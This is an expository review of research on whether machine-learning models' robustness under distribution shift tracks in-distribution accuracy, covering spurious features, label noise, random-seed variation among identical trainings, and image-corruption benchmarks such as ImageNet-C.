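Coloured MNIST is a classic test of whether a model relies on a spurious feature, in this case a digit's colour, which hints at its label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three sets of digits, in which colour points to the right label for 90%, 80% and 10% of images. Standard methods did well on the first two sets and badly on the third. A classifier that used only colour would score 90%, 80% and 10%. Compared with it, a classifier that ignored colour and scored 75% on every set would do worse on a shift from the first set to the second, but far better on a shift from the first to the third.

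Spurious features don't always reverse the line, though. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the number of wrong training labels also matters. They trained small networks on Coloured MNIST until the networks fitted every training example, including some that were deliberately mislabelled. In-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were.

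They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images whose labels were correlated with the region of the world, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The relationship was inverse among networks that had memorised the noisy labels, but positive among those trained on clean labels, despite the spurious correlation. It was also positive, but weaker, among networks that had trained on noisy labels without fitting them all, for example because training stopped early.

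A model can't fit a wrong label using the features that truly determine the class, so it has to use others. Sanyal and colleagues call the irrelevant ones nuisance features, and they prove a bound for linear classifiers that shows how the damage builds up. Suppose that a classifier uses k nuisance features with weights between a and b in size, and that the shift pushes those features against the classifier by g on average, with a random spread of σ. If no input has a score above C before the shift, and C is at most kag, then the probability that the shift turns a positive answer into a negative one is at least

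$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(ag - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 b^2}.$$

When a = b = 0.1, g = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the bound is zero with 40 nuisance features, 22% with 50 and 99% with 100. The total push grows in proportion to k, while its random variation grows only in proportion to √k.

In Miller and colleagues' model, the shift's direction is unrelated to the classifier's weights, so its effects mostly cancel. Here, the effects are assumed to add up and lower the classifier's accuracy. The result depends mostly on that assumption, which is plausible when a deployment weakens or reverses a shortcut that every model has learned.

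In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. Their image experiments are extreme cases, since they created the spurious correlations deliberately and few real datasets have labels as noisy as those on their satellite images. The results show that the line can reverse and that wrong labels and memorisation are things to check for, but they don't show how often it reverses in practice.

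### Whether the usual benchmarks would notice

Inverse relationships may also be rare in published work because the benchmarks seldom contain shifts that would produce them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that careful ordinary training matched the best specialised methods across seven datasets meant to test generalisation to new domains. This was odd, because several of those methods were designed to avoid spurious features, whereas ordinary training uses whatever predicts the label.

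Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the result to the choice of test data. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line. They argue that these datasets are misspecified for testing reliance on spurious features, because a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the shifted test.

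*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the positive X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. It would remain accurate at a new hospital with similar practices, but its accuracy would fall among untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

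The article also repeats the researchers' advice to prefer benchmarks without the line. This is a reasonable first filter, but a missing line is weak evidence that a benchmark tests for spurious features. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 also makes models follow the line less closely, and Miller and colleagues explain this using only the covariance of the images. A benchmark with the line can still be the right test for someone who expects that particular shift, such as a shift to next year's satellite photographs.

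More accurate models can also do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for groups of examples where this happens. They found groups for which the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was as low as −0.9, some of which contained more than half of the test set. On the examples that models most often misclassify, the correlation was close to zero, so these groups were not just the hardest examples.

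Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of a shifted test comes from a group on which the more accurate model does worse. Model A has 80% in-distribution accuracy and scores 50% on the group and 60% on the rest. Model B has 90% in-distribution accuracy and scores 45% on the group and 75% on the rest. Averaged over the whole test, A scores 56% and B scores 63%, so B looks more robust, but a user whose data resemble the group would do better with A.

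Searching thousands of images for a negative correlation could also produce one by chance, particularly with few models. The researchers therefore stress that the groups are semantically coherent, meaning that the images in each group share something recognisable. If they are right, one shifted test set can contain several shifts that favour different models.

### The scatter around the line

Equally accurate models can still differ under shift even when the fit is very good. Suppose the shifted scores in a wide collection of models have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.99, the standard deviation around the line is a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points for models that score near 80% under shift. If all of that spread reflected real differences between models, the best of 50 equally accurate models would score almost four points above their average.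 With an R² of 0.44, as for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation around the line would be about 12 points.

Some of this scatter is noise in the tests, and small studies provide little evidence about the rest. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from several sources as the mix of labels changes, compares five training runs with different random seeds. The score on the worst-performing group in distribution did not correlate strongly with the same score under shift. But with five runs, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends to ±0.88, so the comparison could have missed even a strong relationship.

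Each R² value measures the scatter around the line for a single shift. A network two points above the line for fog could be above or below the line for CIFAR-10.2, and both lines would look the same either way.

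## Do identically trained models keep their ranking from one stress test to the next?

If copies of a model that differ only in their random seed keep the same ranking from one shift to another, their training runs must have differed by chance in something that helps under both. General competence and training method can't explain the consistent ranking among such copies.

### Fifty copies of an image classifier

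In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, on ImageNet 30 times from the same checkpoint. The ResNet-50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, and the BiT copies averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

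One stress test used the highest severity of ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the ordinary test images. The other used ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test | ResNet-50: mean (standard deviation) | Most that noise could explain | BiT: mean (standard deviation) | Most that noise could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
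| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 0.18 | 55.5% (0.8) | 0.22 |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 0.13 | 46.2% (1.9) | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 0.13 | 51.5% (0.8) | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 0.22 | 72.3% (0.2) | 0.20 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | – | 52.0% (0.5) | – |

The noise columns show the largest standard deviation that sampling alone can produce, √(p(1−p)/50,000), where p is the average accuracy and 50,000 is the number of images per corruption. The actual noise is smaller because copies of a network tend to fail on the same images.

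The copies clearly differ on pixelated images. If their scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would be about 11 points apart on this test, where the average copy scores below 20%. Noise explains less than 1% of the variance in their scores. On the brightness test, however, noise could explain about half of the variance among the ResNets and all of it among the BiT copies.

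D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's ranking on one corruption was a poor predictor of its ranking on another. Correlations between corruptions were weak in both ensembles, and every 95% interval contained zero. Ordinary accuracy was no better at predicting performance on any of the corruptions.

### What fifty copies can rule out

An interval that contains zero also limits how large the observed correlation can have been. With 50 models it must have been below about 0.28, and with 30 models below about 0.36. (The text of the paper describes the intervals as Pearson's, while the caption of the figure that shows the correlations calls them Spearman's. For roughly normal scores the two are almost equal at this size, so the discrepancy would matter only if a few copies were outliers.)

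The true correlations could be somewhat higher. If a pair of corruptions had a true correlation of 0.3, the interval from 50 models would still contain zero about 44% of the time, so one pair alone is weak evidence. But the four corruptions in the table form six pairs. If all six had a true correlation of 0.3, every interval would contain zero only about 1% of the time, treating the pairs as independent. If all six were at 0.15, that would happen about 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the six correlations aren't all moderate, but they could all be small, or a particular pair could have a moderate one.

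Noise makes up at most a few percent of the variance on the pixelation, contrast and motion blur tests, so it is a poor explanation for the weak correlations among them. It could obscure a relationship with brightness, though, where a true correlation of 0.4 might appear as less than 0.3.

Correlations this low make a stress test nearly useless for choosing a copy that will do well under a different corruption. Of 50 ResNets, the one that does best under motion blur should score about 1.6 points above average there. The copy with the highest score on pixelated images would be about 0.4 points above average under motion blur if the correlation were 0.28, and less if it were lower.

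The BiT models differed in more than their random seed. Ten began fine-tuning from zeros, ten from uniform random values and ten from Gaussian ones, so any systematic difference between these schemes would add to the correlations. This might be why the Spearman correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on ObjectNet was higher for BiT (0.47, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71) than for the ResNets (0.22, with an interval that contained zero).

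Pretraining on more data made the copies more alike on some stress tests but not on others. Because the two networks have very different average accuracies, a fair comparison needs the probit scale. On that scale, the BiT copies vary about a quarter as much as the ResNets on pixelation and half as much on motion blur, but equally on contrast and twice as much on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, these chance differences may make up a larger share of the room left for improvement under shift.

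### A thousand copies and different shifts

Jordan's 1,000 identical ImageNet trainings provide stronger evidence on this question. He trained ResNet-18s, which averaged 71.0% on ImageNet, and compared them on five test sets: the ordinary one, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Like ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R contains many sketch-like images.

Across 1,000 models, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, a correlation of about 0.37. For each of the other nine pairs of test sets, the share was below 1%, a correlation weaker than 0.1. Between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet it was 0.1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.34). With this many models, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero is only ±0.06.

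Noise in the measured scores lowers these correlations, and it matters more here than on pixelated images because the copies differ less. If noise made up half of the variance on each test, the 0.37 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.75, and the values below 0.1 to true correlations below 0.2. So a copy that is unusually good at sketches in one collection may well be good at sketches in another, but there is almost no sign that it is also better at recognising objects in unusual positions.

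The one exception is that the ranking carries over between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Jordan attributes this to the two sets containing similar images, both unlike the training data. If so, the ranking carries over because the sets partly test the same shift.

### Are seed differences just luck?

Jordan is also the main sceptic about seeds, because his copies differed on ordinary test data almost entirely by luck. His result need not conflict with the claim that seeds matter, because D'Amour and colleagues found much the same on ordinary images but not on ObjectNet. They compared the differences between copies with those expected if errors fell at random among them. Random errors would often produce differences as large as the real ones on ordinary images (p = 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT), but rarely on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and smaller still for BiT).

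The two studies agree on the size of the effect on ObjectNet, where they overlap. Jordan estimates that real differences between ResNet-18 copies have a standard deviation of 0.18 points, and the measured standard deviation for the ResNet-50 copies was 0.2. They differ mostly in emphasis. Picking the best of 50 copies with a perfect test could gain only about 0.4 points on a shift like ObjectNet, and few developers would train 50 networks for that, but it could gain more than five points on severe pixelation.

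Retraining from the same seed can produce a different network if the recipe changes even slightly. Jordan trained pairs of small networks from the same seed but multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001 early in training. The finished networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. A developer who finds a robust copy must therefore keep the trained network rather than rely on its seed to recreate it.

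To explain why copies diverge mainly under shift, Jordan points to an analysis of logistic regression by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), in which the shifted data lie outside the range of the training data. In a simplified version, one feature is zero in every training example. The update to a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's value, so this weight never moves from its random starting value (assuming no weight decay, which would shrink it). The copies then agree on all ordinary data but give different answers once a shift makes the feature non-zero.

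The same argument extends to two shifts. If the second shift activates a different unused feature, a copy's behaviour there depends on a different random number, so the two rankings are unrelated. If both shifts activate the same feature, the copies keep their order. This explanation fits the pattern among the thousand ResNets, although real networks are far more complicated.

It also implies that starting every copy from the same pretrained weights should reduce the differences between them, since the unused weights would no longer be random. This is only partly true in practice, because the BiT copies all started from one checkpoint and still differed, as did the language models in the next experiment.

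Training that is too short or unstable also creates real differences between copies, including on ordinary data. After only 4 passes through CIFAR-10, Jordan's small networks had a real standard deviation of 0.52 points, compared with 0.033 after 64. When he fine-tuned the language model BERT 1,000 times to detect paraphrases, it was 0.21 points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one. Two stress tests could rank copies like the large BERTs similarly just because some training runs went badly, so researchers comparing seeds need to check that ordinary accuracy is stable.

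### Language models that learn different shortcuts

The differences between copies are largest on text tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples.

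The stress test was HANS, which contains sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. A model that relies only on shared words will predict that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so most copies were applying the shortcut, some of them almost every time.

McCoy and colleagues didn't report correlations between the parts of HANS, but their figures allow an estimate for five types of sentence that target the word-overlap shortcut. The variance of an average depends on how closely its parts vary together:

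$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_i x_i\right) = \frac{1}{25}\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} r_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\right).$$

The standard deviations for the five types are 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points, and the standard deviation of the average is 12. These figures imply a typical correlation between types of about 0.8. Because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1, but even at the low end the copies mostly kept their ranking from one type to the next. A copy that did well on sentences with swapped subjects and objects also tended to do well on those with relative clauses or prepositional phrases.

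Later work supports the idea that these copies differ in strategy and not just in luck. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues (2022) about the same 100 models. Two networks are connected if one can move from the weights of one to the weights of the other without passing through much worse networks. Grouping the 100 models by whether they are connected gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their score on the word-overlap part of HANS. One group uses syntax with some success, while the other treats a sentence more like a bag of words.

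The sentences in HANS vary, but they all test for the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues measured how models perform across tests for different weaknesses. They pretrained the large version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times on MNLI, where the 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. They then ran 12 stress tests: HANS, a test of numerical reasoning, and five kinds of change to the text, each in two versions. The "matched" version uses the genres of text in the training data, and the "mismatched" version uses other genres.

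| Stress tests compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Antonyms, matched and mismatched | 0.8 |
| Spelling errors, matched and mismatched | 0.8 |
| Length mismatch, matched and mismatched | 0.3 |
| Negation and word overlap | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Negation and spelling errors | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Negation and numerical reasoning | 0.3 |
| Antonyms and length mismatch | −0.3 to 0.2 |
| HANS and each of the other tests | −0.1 to 0.2 |

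The models' ranking by robustness to spelling errors mostly stays the same when the genre changes, but it predicts their ranking under other kinds of change much less well. Among different kinds of change, rankings correlate most between the negation and word overlap tests, which both add a meaningless phrase to the text. Rankings on HANS, where the failures are largest, are almost unrelated to rankings on the other tests.

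Differences in ordinary accuracy don't explain the moderate correlations. Performance on the matched versions of the negation and spelling-error tests correlates at 0.4, and controlling for MNLI accuracy lowers this only to about 0.37.

A bigger worry is that the 100 models come in five families of 20, with each family fine-tuned from its own pretrained checkpoint. A correlation of 0.3 would be clearly different from zero if all 100 models were independent, but models from the same checkpoint may score alike. D'Amour and colleagues compare the variance between families with the variance within them, and report an F statistic of 25 for matched spelling errors. If this is the usual F statistic from an analysis of variance, slightly more than half of the variation in those scores depends on which checkpoint a model came from. If one checkpoint happened to be good at both spelling errors and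 negation, the two tests would correlate across all 100 models even if they were unrelated within every family. A developer choosing among fine-tunings of a single checkpoint needs the correlation within a family, which may be higher or lower than the pooled values in the table.

A study with more pretraining seeds would help. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 copies of the base version of BERT, pretrained with different seeds, for this kind of research. They compared these models with the original BERT on ordinary test data for a range of language tasks, so their results don't show whether rankings carry over between shifts. They also developed a way to calculate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the test examples. It is designed for average performance, but resampling both would be a sensible starting point for calculating the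 uncertainty in a correlation between stress tests, which also depends on which seeds and examples are used.

Even with 25 checkpoints, a correlation of zero would have an interval of about ±0.4. All of these ensembles consist of BERT models or ResNets, which are small by 2026 standards, so applying the results to current large language models involves some guesswork.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that copies of BERT differ in how much they rely on gender stereotypes. In a task that scores the similarity of two sentences, the correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, the overall scores of the five pretrained checkpoints differed by more than those of the top six models on the public leaderboard. The checkpoints' scores varied more on individual categories, such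 as race or religion, than overall. This hints that a checkpoint that does well on one category often does worse on another, but five checkpoints are too few to establish this.

### Medical models

The medical cases in the same paper show that identically trained models can differ in ways that matter to patients, but the cases are too small to show whether a ranking carries over. The test of the ten retina models used only 287 images from the unfamiliar camera, compared with 3,712 ordinary ones. The models' results varied more on the unfamiliar camera, and the smaller sample doesn't easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted risk and actual disease) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

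The evidence is weaker for skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier and compared their accuracy across patients' skin types. For three of the four types, the variation between copies was compatible with sampling noise. For the fourth, which made up about a fifth of the test images, the variation was larger than expected from noise alone (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

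Researchers trained five copies of each of three network designs to predict kidney injury from hospital records. One stress test shifted the time of day of each record, and the other also removed lab tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied more between models, especially in the test with both changes. Two copies that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions under these shifts, mostly at different times or for different patients. Even a strong correlation between results on the two tests would be weak evidence that rankings carry over to other shifts, because the second test includes the change made in the first.

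D'Amour and colleagues compared far more models in a genetic example. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure by choosing differently among genetic variants that almost always occur together. Performance on British test data had a Spearman correlation of only 0.135 (interval 0.07 to 0.20) with performance on people from other backgrounds. The estimate is precise but covers only one shift, so we can't tell from it whether the predictors that transferred well to this group would also do well under other shifts.

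### Averaging the copies instead

A developer with many copies can also combine their predictions instead of choosing one. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with groups of up to 50 ResNets. Larger groups did better on both ordinary images and the stress tests. The more the copies varied on a test, the more of them it took to beat the best single copy, and on pixelated images even all 50 combined did not beat it.

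They take this as an argument for selecting a model with the right behaviour rather than averaging. That makes sense when the developer knows which shift is coming and has a test for it. But a developer can identify the copy that beats the average of all 50 on pixelated images only by testing on pixelated images, and the weak correlations between corruptions give little reason to expect that copy to beat the average under motion blur too.

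## Does robustness to one image corruption or attack extend to others?

A ranking of networks by robustness is most likely to carry over between two corruptions of the same photographs, because the objects and correct answers stay the same. Even in this case, networks trained the same way except for the random seed mostly failed to keep their order. A method that changes what a network learns might produce larger differences in robustness, and these might hold across corruptions.

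### How ImageNet-C is built

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption algorithms to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four families: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for small images.

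For a corruption c, let E with subscripts s and c be a model's error rate at severity s. Its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, keeps hard corruptions such as fog from counting for more than easy ones such as brightness. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better.

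Among networks trained only on clean images, errors on different corruptions mostly fell together as ordinary accuracy rose, and Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute most of the progress in robustness up to 2019 to accuracy. Their figures include exceptions, though. A version of VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 misclassify almost the same share of ordinary images (25.8% and 25.6%), but their mean corruption errors are 81.6 and 73.4. Plain VGG-19 has lower error than ResNet-18 on ordinary images, fog and brightness, but higher error on the other 13 corruptions, including a gap of 22 points of corruption error on pixelation.

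The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are also a narrow sample. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that they include several types of noise and blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation.

### Training on one kind of noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained nine ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on one version of the same images, such as ordinary colour, low contrast or added noise. The task had 16 categories, so guessing would score 6.25%. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it had trained on, when the people saw the images for a fifth of a second.

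Geirhos and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of noise hardly transferred to another. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises reached only 11–14% accuracy on the noise they had missed, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

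A year later, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) got much better transfer in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Training a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise raised its ImageNet accuracy under impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, from 42% to 68%. In another experiment, they trained networks on small images with all the available corruptions except one. When impulse noise was the one left out, the networks scored 90% on it, compared with 54% after ordinary training.

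The most likely reason for the disagreement is the strength of the noise. Ordinary networks were near chance on the noises that Geirhos and colleagues used, whereas Yin and colleagues averaged over severities at which an ordinary network kept much of its accuracy. The 2018 tests with uniform noise also converted the images to grey and cut their contrast to 30%, and this combination may have made transfer harder. So robustness to one noise can extend to another, but the 2018 result is a reason not to assume that it will when the noise is heavy.

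### The frequency account

Training on noise also has drawbacks. This table shows accuracies that Yin and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. The low-pass network used a filter to remove fine detail from its input images. AutoAugment trains on a learned mixture of image transformations, but Yin and colleagues removed the two that appear in the benchmark.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
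|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% | 78% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 60% | 86% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% | 85% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 92% | 71% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% | 95% |

A developer who chose between the first two networks by accuracy under shot noise would pick the one that does 25 points worse under changed contrast.

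Yin and colleagues explain this pattern in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up its broad patches of light and colour, while high-frequency waves make up its edges, texture and grain. Most of the energy in natural photographs is at low frequencies.

A corruption has a frequency profile too, which one can find by subtracting the original image from the corrupted one. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so compared with a photograph it is mostly high-frequency. Many blurs act on fine detail as well. Fog and contrast change mainly the low frequencies. If X is an image, C(X) its corrupted version and H a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the high-frequency share of a corruption is

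$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}.$$

Networks can recognise objects from coarse patterns or fine detail alone. ImageNet models reached more than 30% accuracy on images filtered down to blobs of colour, and about 50% on images whose remaining detail was nearly invisible to people. Training with noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to rely on coarse patterns. This makes it more robust to corruptions that disturb fine detail but less robust to those that disturb coarse patterns.

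A small invented model reproduces this trade-off. Suppose a network scores an image by averaging a detail cue and a coarse cue, and each cue equals 1 plus random noise, with variance v_d for detail and v_c for coarse information. The network is right when the weighted average is positive. With weight w on detail, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{w^2 v_d + (1-w)^2 v_c}}\right).$$

When both variances are 1, the best weight is 0.5. If training raises v_d to 9, the best weight on detail drops to 0.1.

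| | Ordinary images | Detail disturbed (v_d = 9) | Coarse cue disturbed (v_c = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% | 74% | 74% |
| Weights learned with noisy detail | 87% | 85% | 64% |

The noise-trained network gains 11 points when the detail is disturbed, loses 10 points when the coarse cue is disturbed, and loses slightly on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network also gains in the first case and loses in the other two.

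The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that changed image frequencies directly. Yin and colleagues added waves of a single frequency and fixed strength to test images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and training on noise made it less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the very lowest. In ImageNet networks, adding a filter that removed coarse information from the input raised accuracy under fog from 57% to 65% and under changed contrast from 44% to 49%, but lowered it under Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%. Training on noise instead lowered accuracy under fog and changed contrast and raised it under Gaussian noise.

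Frequency explains the direction of these effects better than their size. On CIFAR-10-C, the filter that removed detail gained only about 7 points under shot noise, while training on Gaussian noise gained 25. Noise also affects low frequencies, which this filter does not remove, so the network trained on noise must have learned to handle it in some way beyond ignoring fine detail.

The account fails on one test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise" that had the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though the network became more robust to low-frequency waves. They hypothesize that networks can easily learn to ignore fine detail but can't ignore the coarse information that makes up most of a photograph. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds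 that random changes at low frequencies destroy the normal statistics of natural images.

Training on more varied transformations avoids some of the trade-off. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every CIFAR-10-C corruption except pixelation. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding waves from across the frequency spectrum to an already varied mix of training transformations made a network much less sensitive to waves at all frequencies. But the fog-noise experiment suggests that resistance to artificial waves may not carry over to fog.

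The choice of average can also change whether a method appears to improve robustness. Yin and colleagues trained another network on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. Its average accuracy over the corruptions was higher than that of an ordinarily trained network (81% against 77%), but its mCE, computed relative to that network, was worse (108 against 100). The adversarially trained network did worse on corruptions where the ordinary one made few errors, and mCE magnifies those losses because it divides by the ordinary network's errors.

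### Augmentations that resemble the test

Frequency is one way in which corruptions can be alike. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured likeness more generally. They passed images through an ordinary trained network before and after a transformation, and recorded the average change in the network's last hidden layer. Call this f(t) for a transformation t. The distance between an augmentation scheme (a recipe for altering training images) and a corruption is then

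$$d = \min_{a \in A}\,\bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\bigr\rVert,$$

where A is a large sample of transformations from the scheme and the expectation averages over instances of the corruption.

They use the closest training example rather than the average one because a few relevant examples are enough to keep error low. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

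Mintun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, combinations closer to the corruption tended to give lower error, with a Spearman correlation above 0.6 between distance and error. Distance predicted error poorly for brightness. Some of the similarities were not obvious in advance. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of an image helps with motion blur because the result looks like a blur.

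This is a problem for ImageNet-C as a test of general robustness. Researchers normally remove the test corruptions from their training transformations, but similar ones can remain. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark. They made 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C by their measure, and set the severities so that the two benchmarks would be about equally hard for a network with default training. They chose the corruptions before looking at any method's performance.

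The table gives the reduction in error compared with default training, in percentage points.

| Method | What it adds to training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Learned mix of transformations | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Images repainted in other styles | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | Noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | Blends of several transformations | 8.9 | 5.3 |
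| ANT | Noise learned to be difficult | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | Images altered through another network | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | Both of the above | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method kept some of its ImageNet-C gain on the new corruptions, but Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth, while AutoAugment kept almost two thirds. Patch Gaussian beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lost to it by 0.9 on the new corruptions. Still, the seven methods ranked similarly on the two sets of corruptions (Spearman correlation 0.82). That estimate is rough because there are only seven methods (the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.97), two of them share a component, and the last three used networks trained with different settings from the default network.

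The gains on the new corruptions were also uneven. If two of the ten corruptions were excluded, the results for Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have been almost the same as for default training. Even the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix cut error by only about 2 points on one corruption, compared with 31 on another.

By contrast, five models that owed their robustness mainly to architecture or extra data didn't have consistently higher error on the new corruptions. Their ranking also stayed the same, except that two models only 0.1 points apart on ImageNet-C swapped places. This supports the view that the augmentation methods did worse on the new corruptions because their augmentations resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The stable ranking is weaker evidence, because the five models vary widely in general competence.

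Mintun and colleagues suggest holding out some corruptions for a final test, as with any other data. Hendrycks and Dietterich had supplied four extra corruptions for developing methods, one per family, but these look so much like the other 15 that doing well on both sets is weak evidence of general robustness.

### Milder and stronger versions of one shift

Robustness can fail to carry over even when only the strength of a corruption changes. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits at ten increasing levels. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to improve generalisation.

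With ordinary training, the small networks that did best at level 4 averaged 78% at that level, 48% at level 5 and 26% at level 6. A ResNet-50 did better, with 97%, 84% and 55%. A developer who stopped testing at level 4 would have had no warning of the sharp drop at levels 5 and 6.

Accuracy can fall steeply without changing how methods rank, however. Across the nine methods the paper tabulates, the Spearman correlation between accuracies at levels 4 and 5 is 0.97 on the small network and 0.93 on the ResNet-50. Between levels 4 and 6, it is 0.93 and 0.80. The ranking mostly held over a small increase in severity, but accuracies at level 4 ranged widely, from 74% to 94% on the small network, which makes a ranking easier to preserve. In the larger pool, Li, Hong and colleagues found that the individual models that did best under mild noise were often much worse than others under strong noise.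 CNS-Bench reported similar reversals for image models in 2025.

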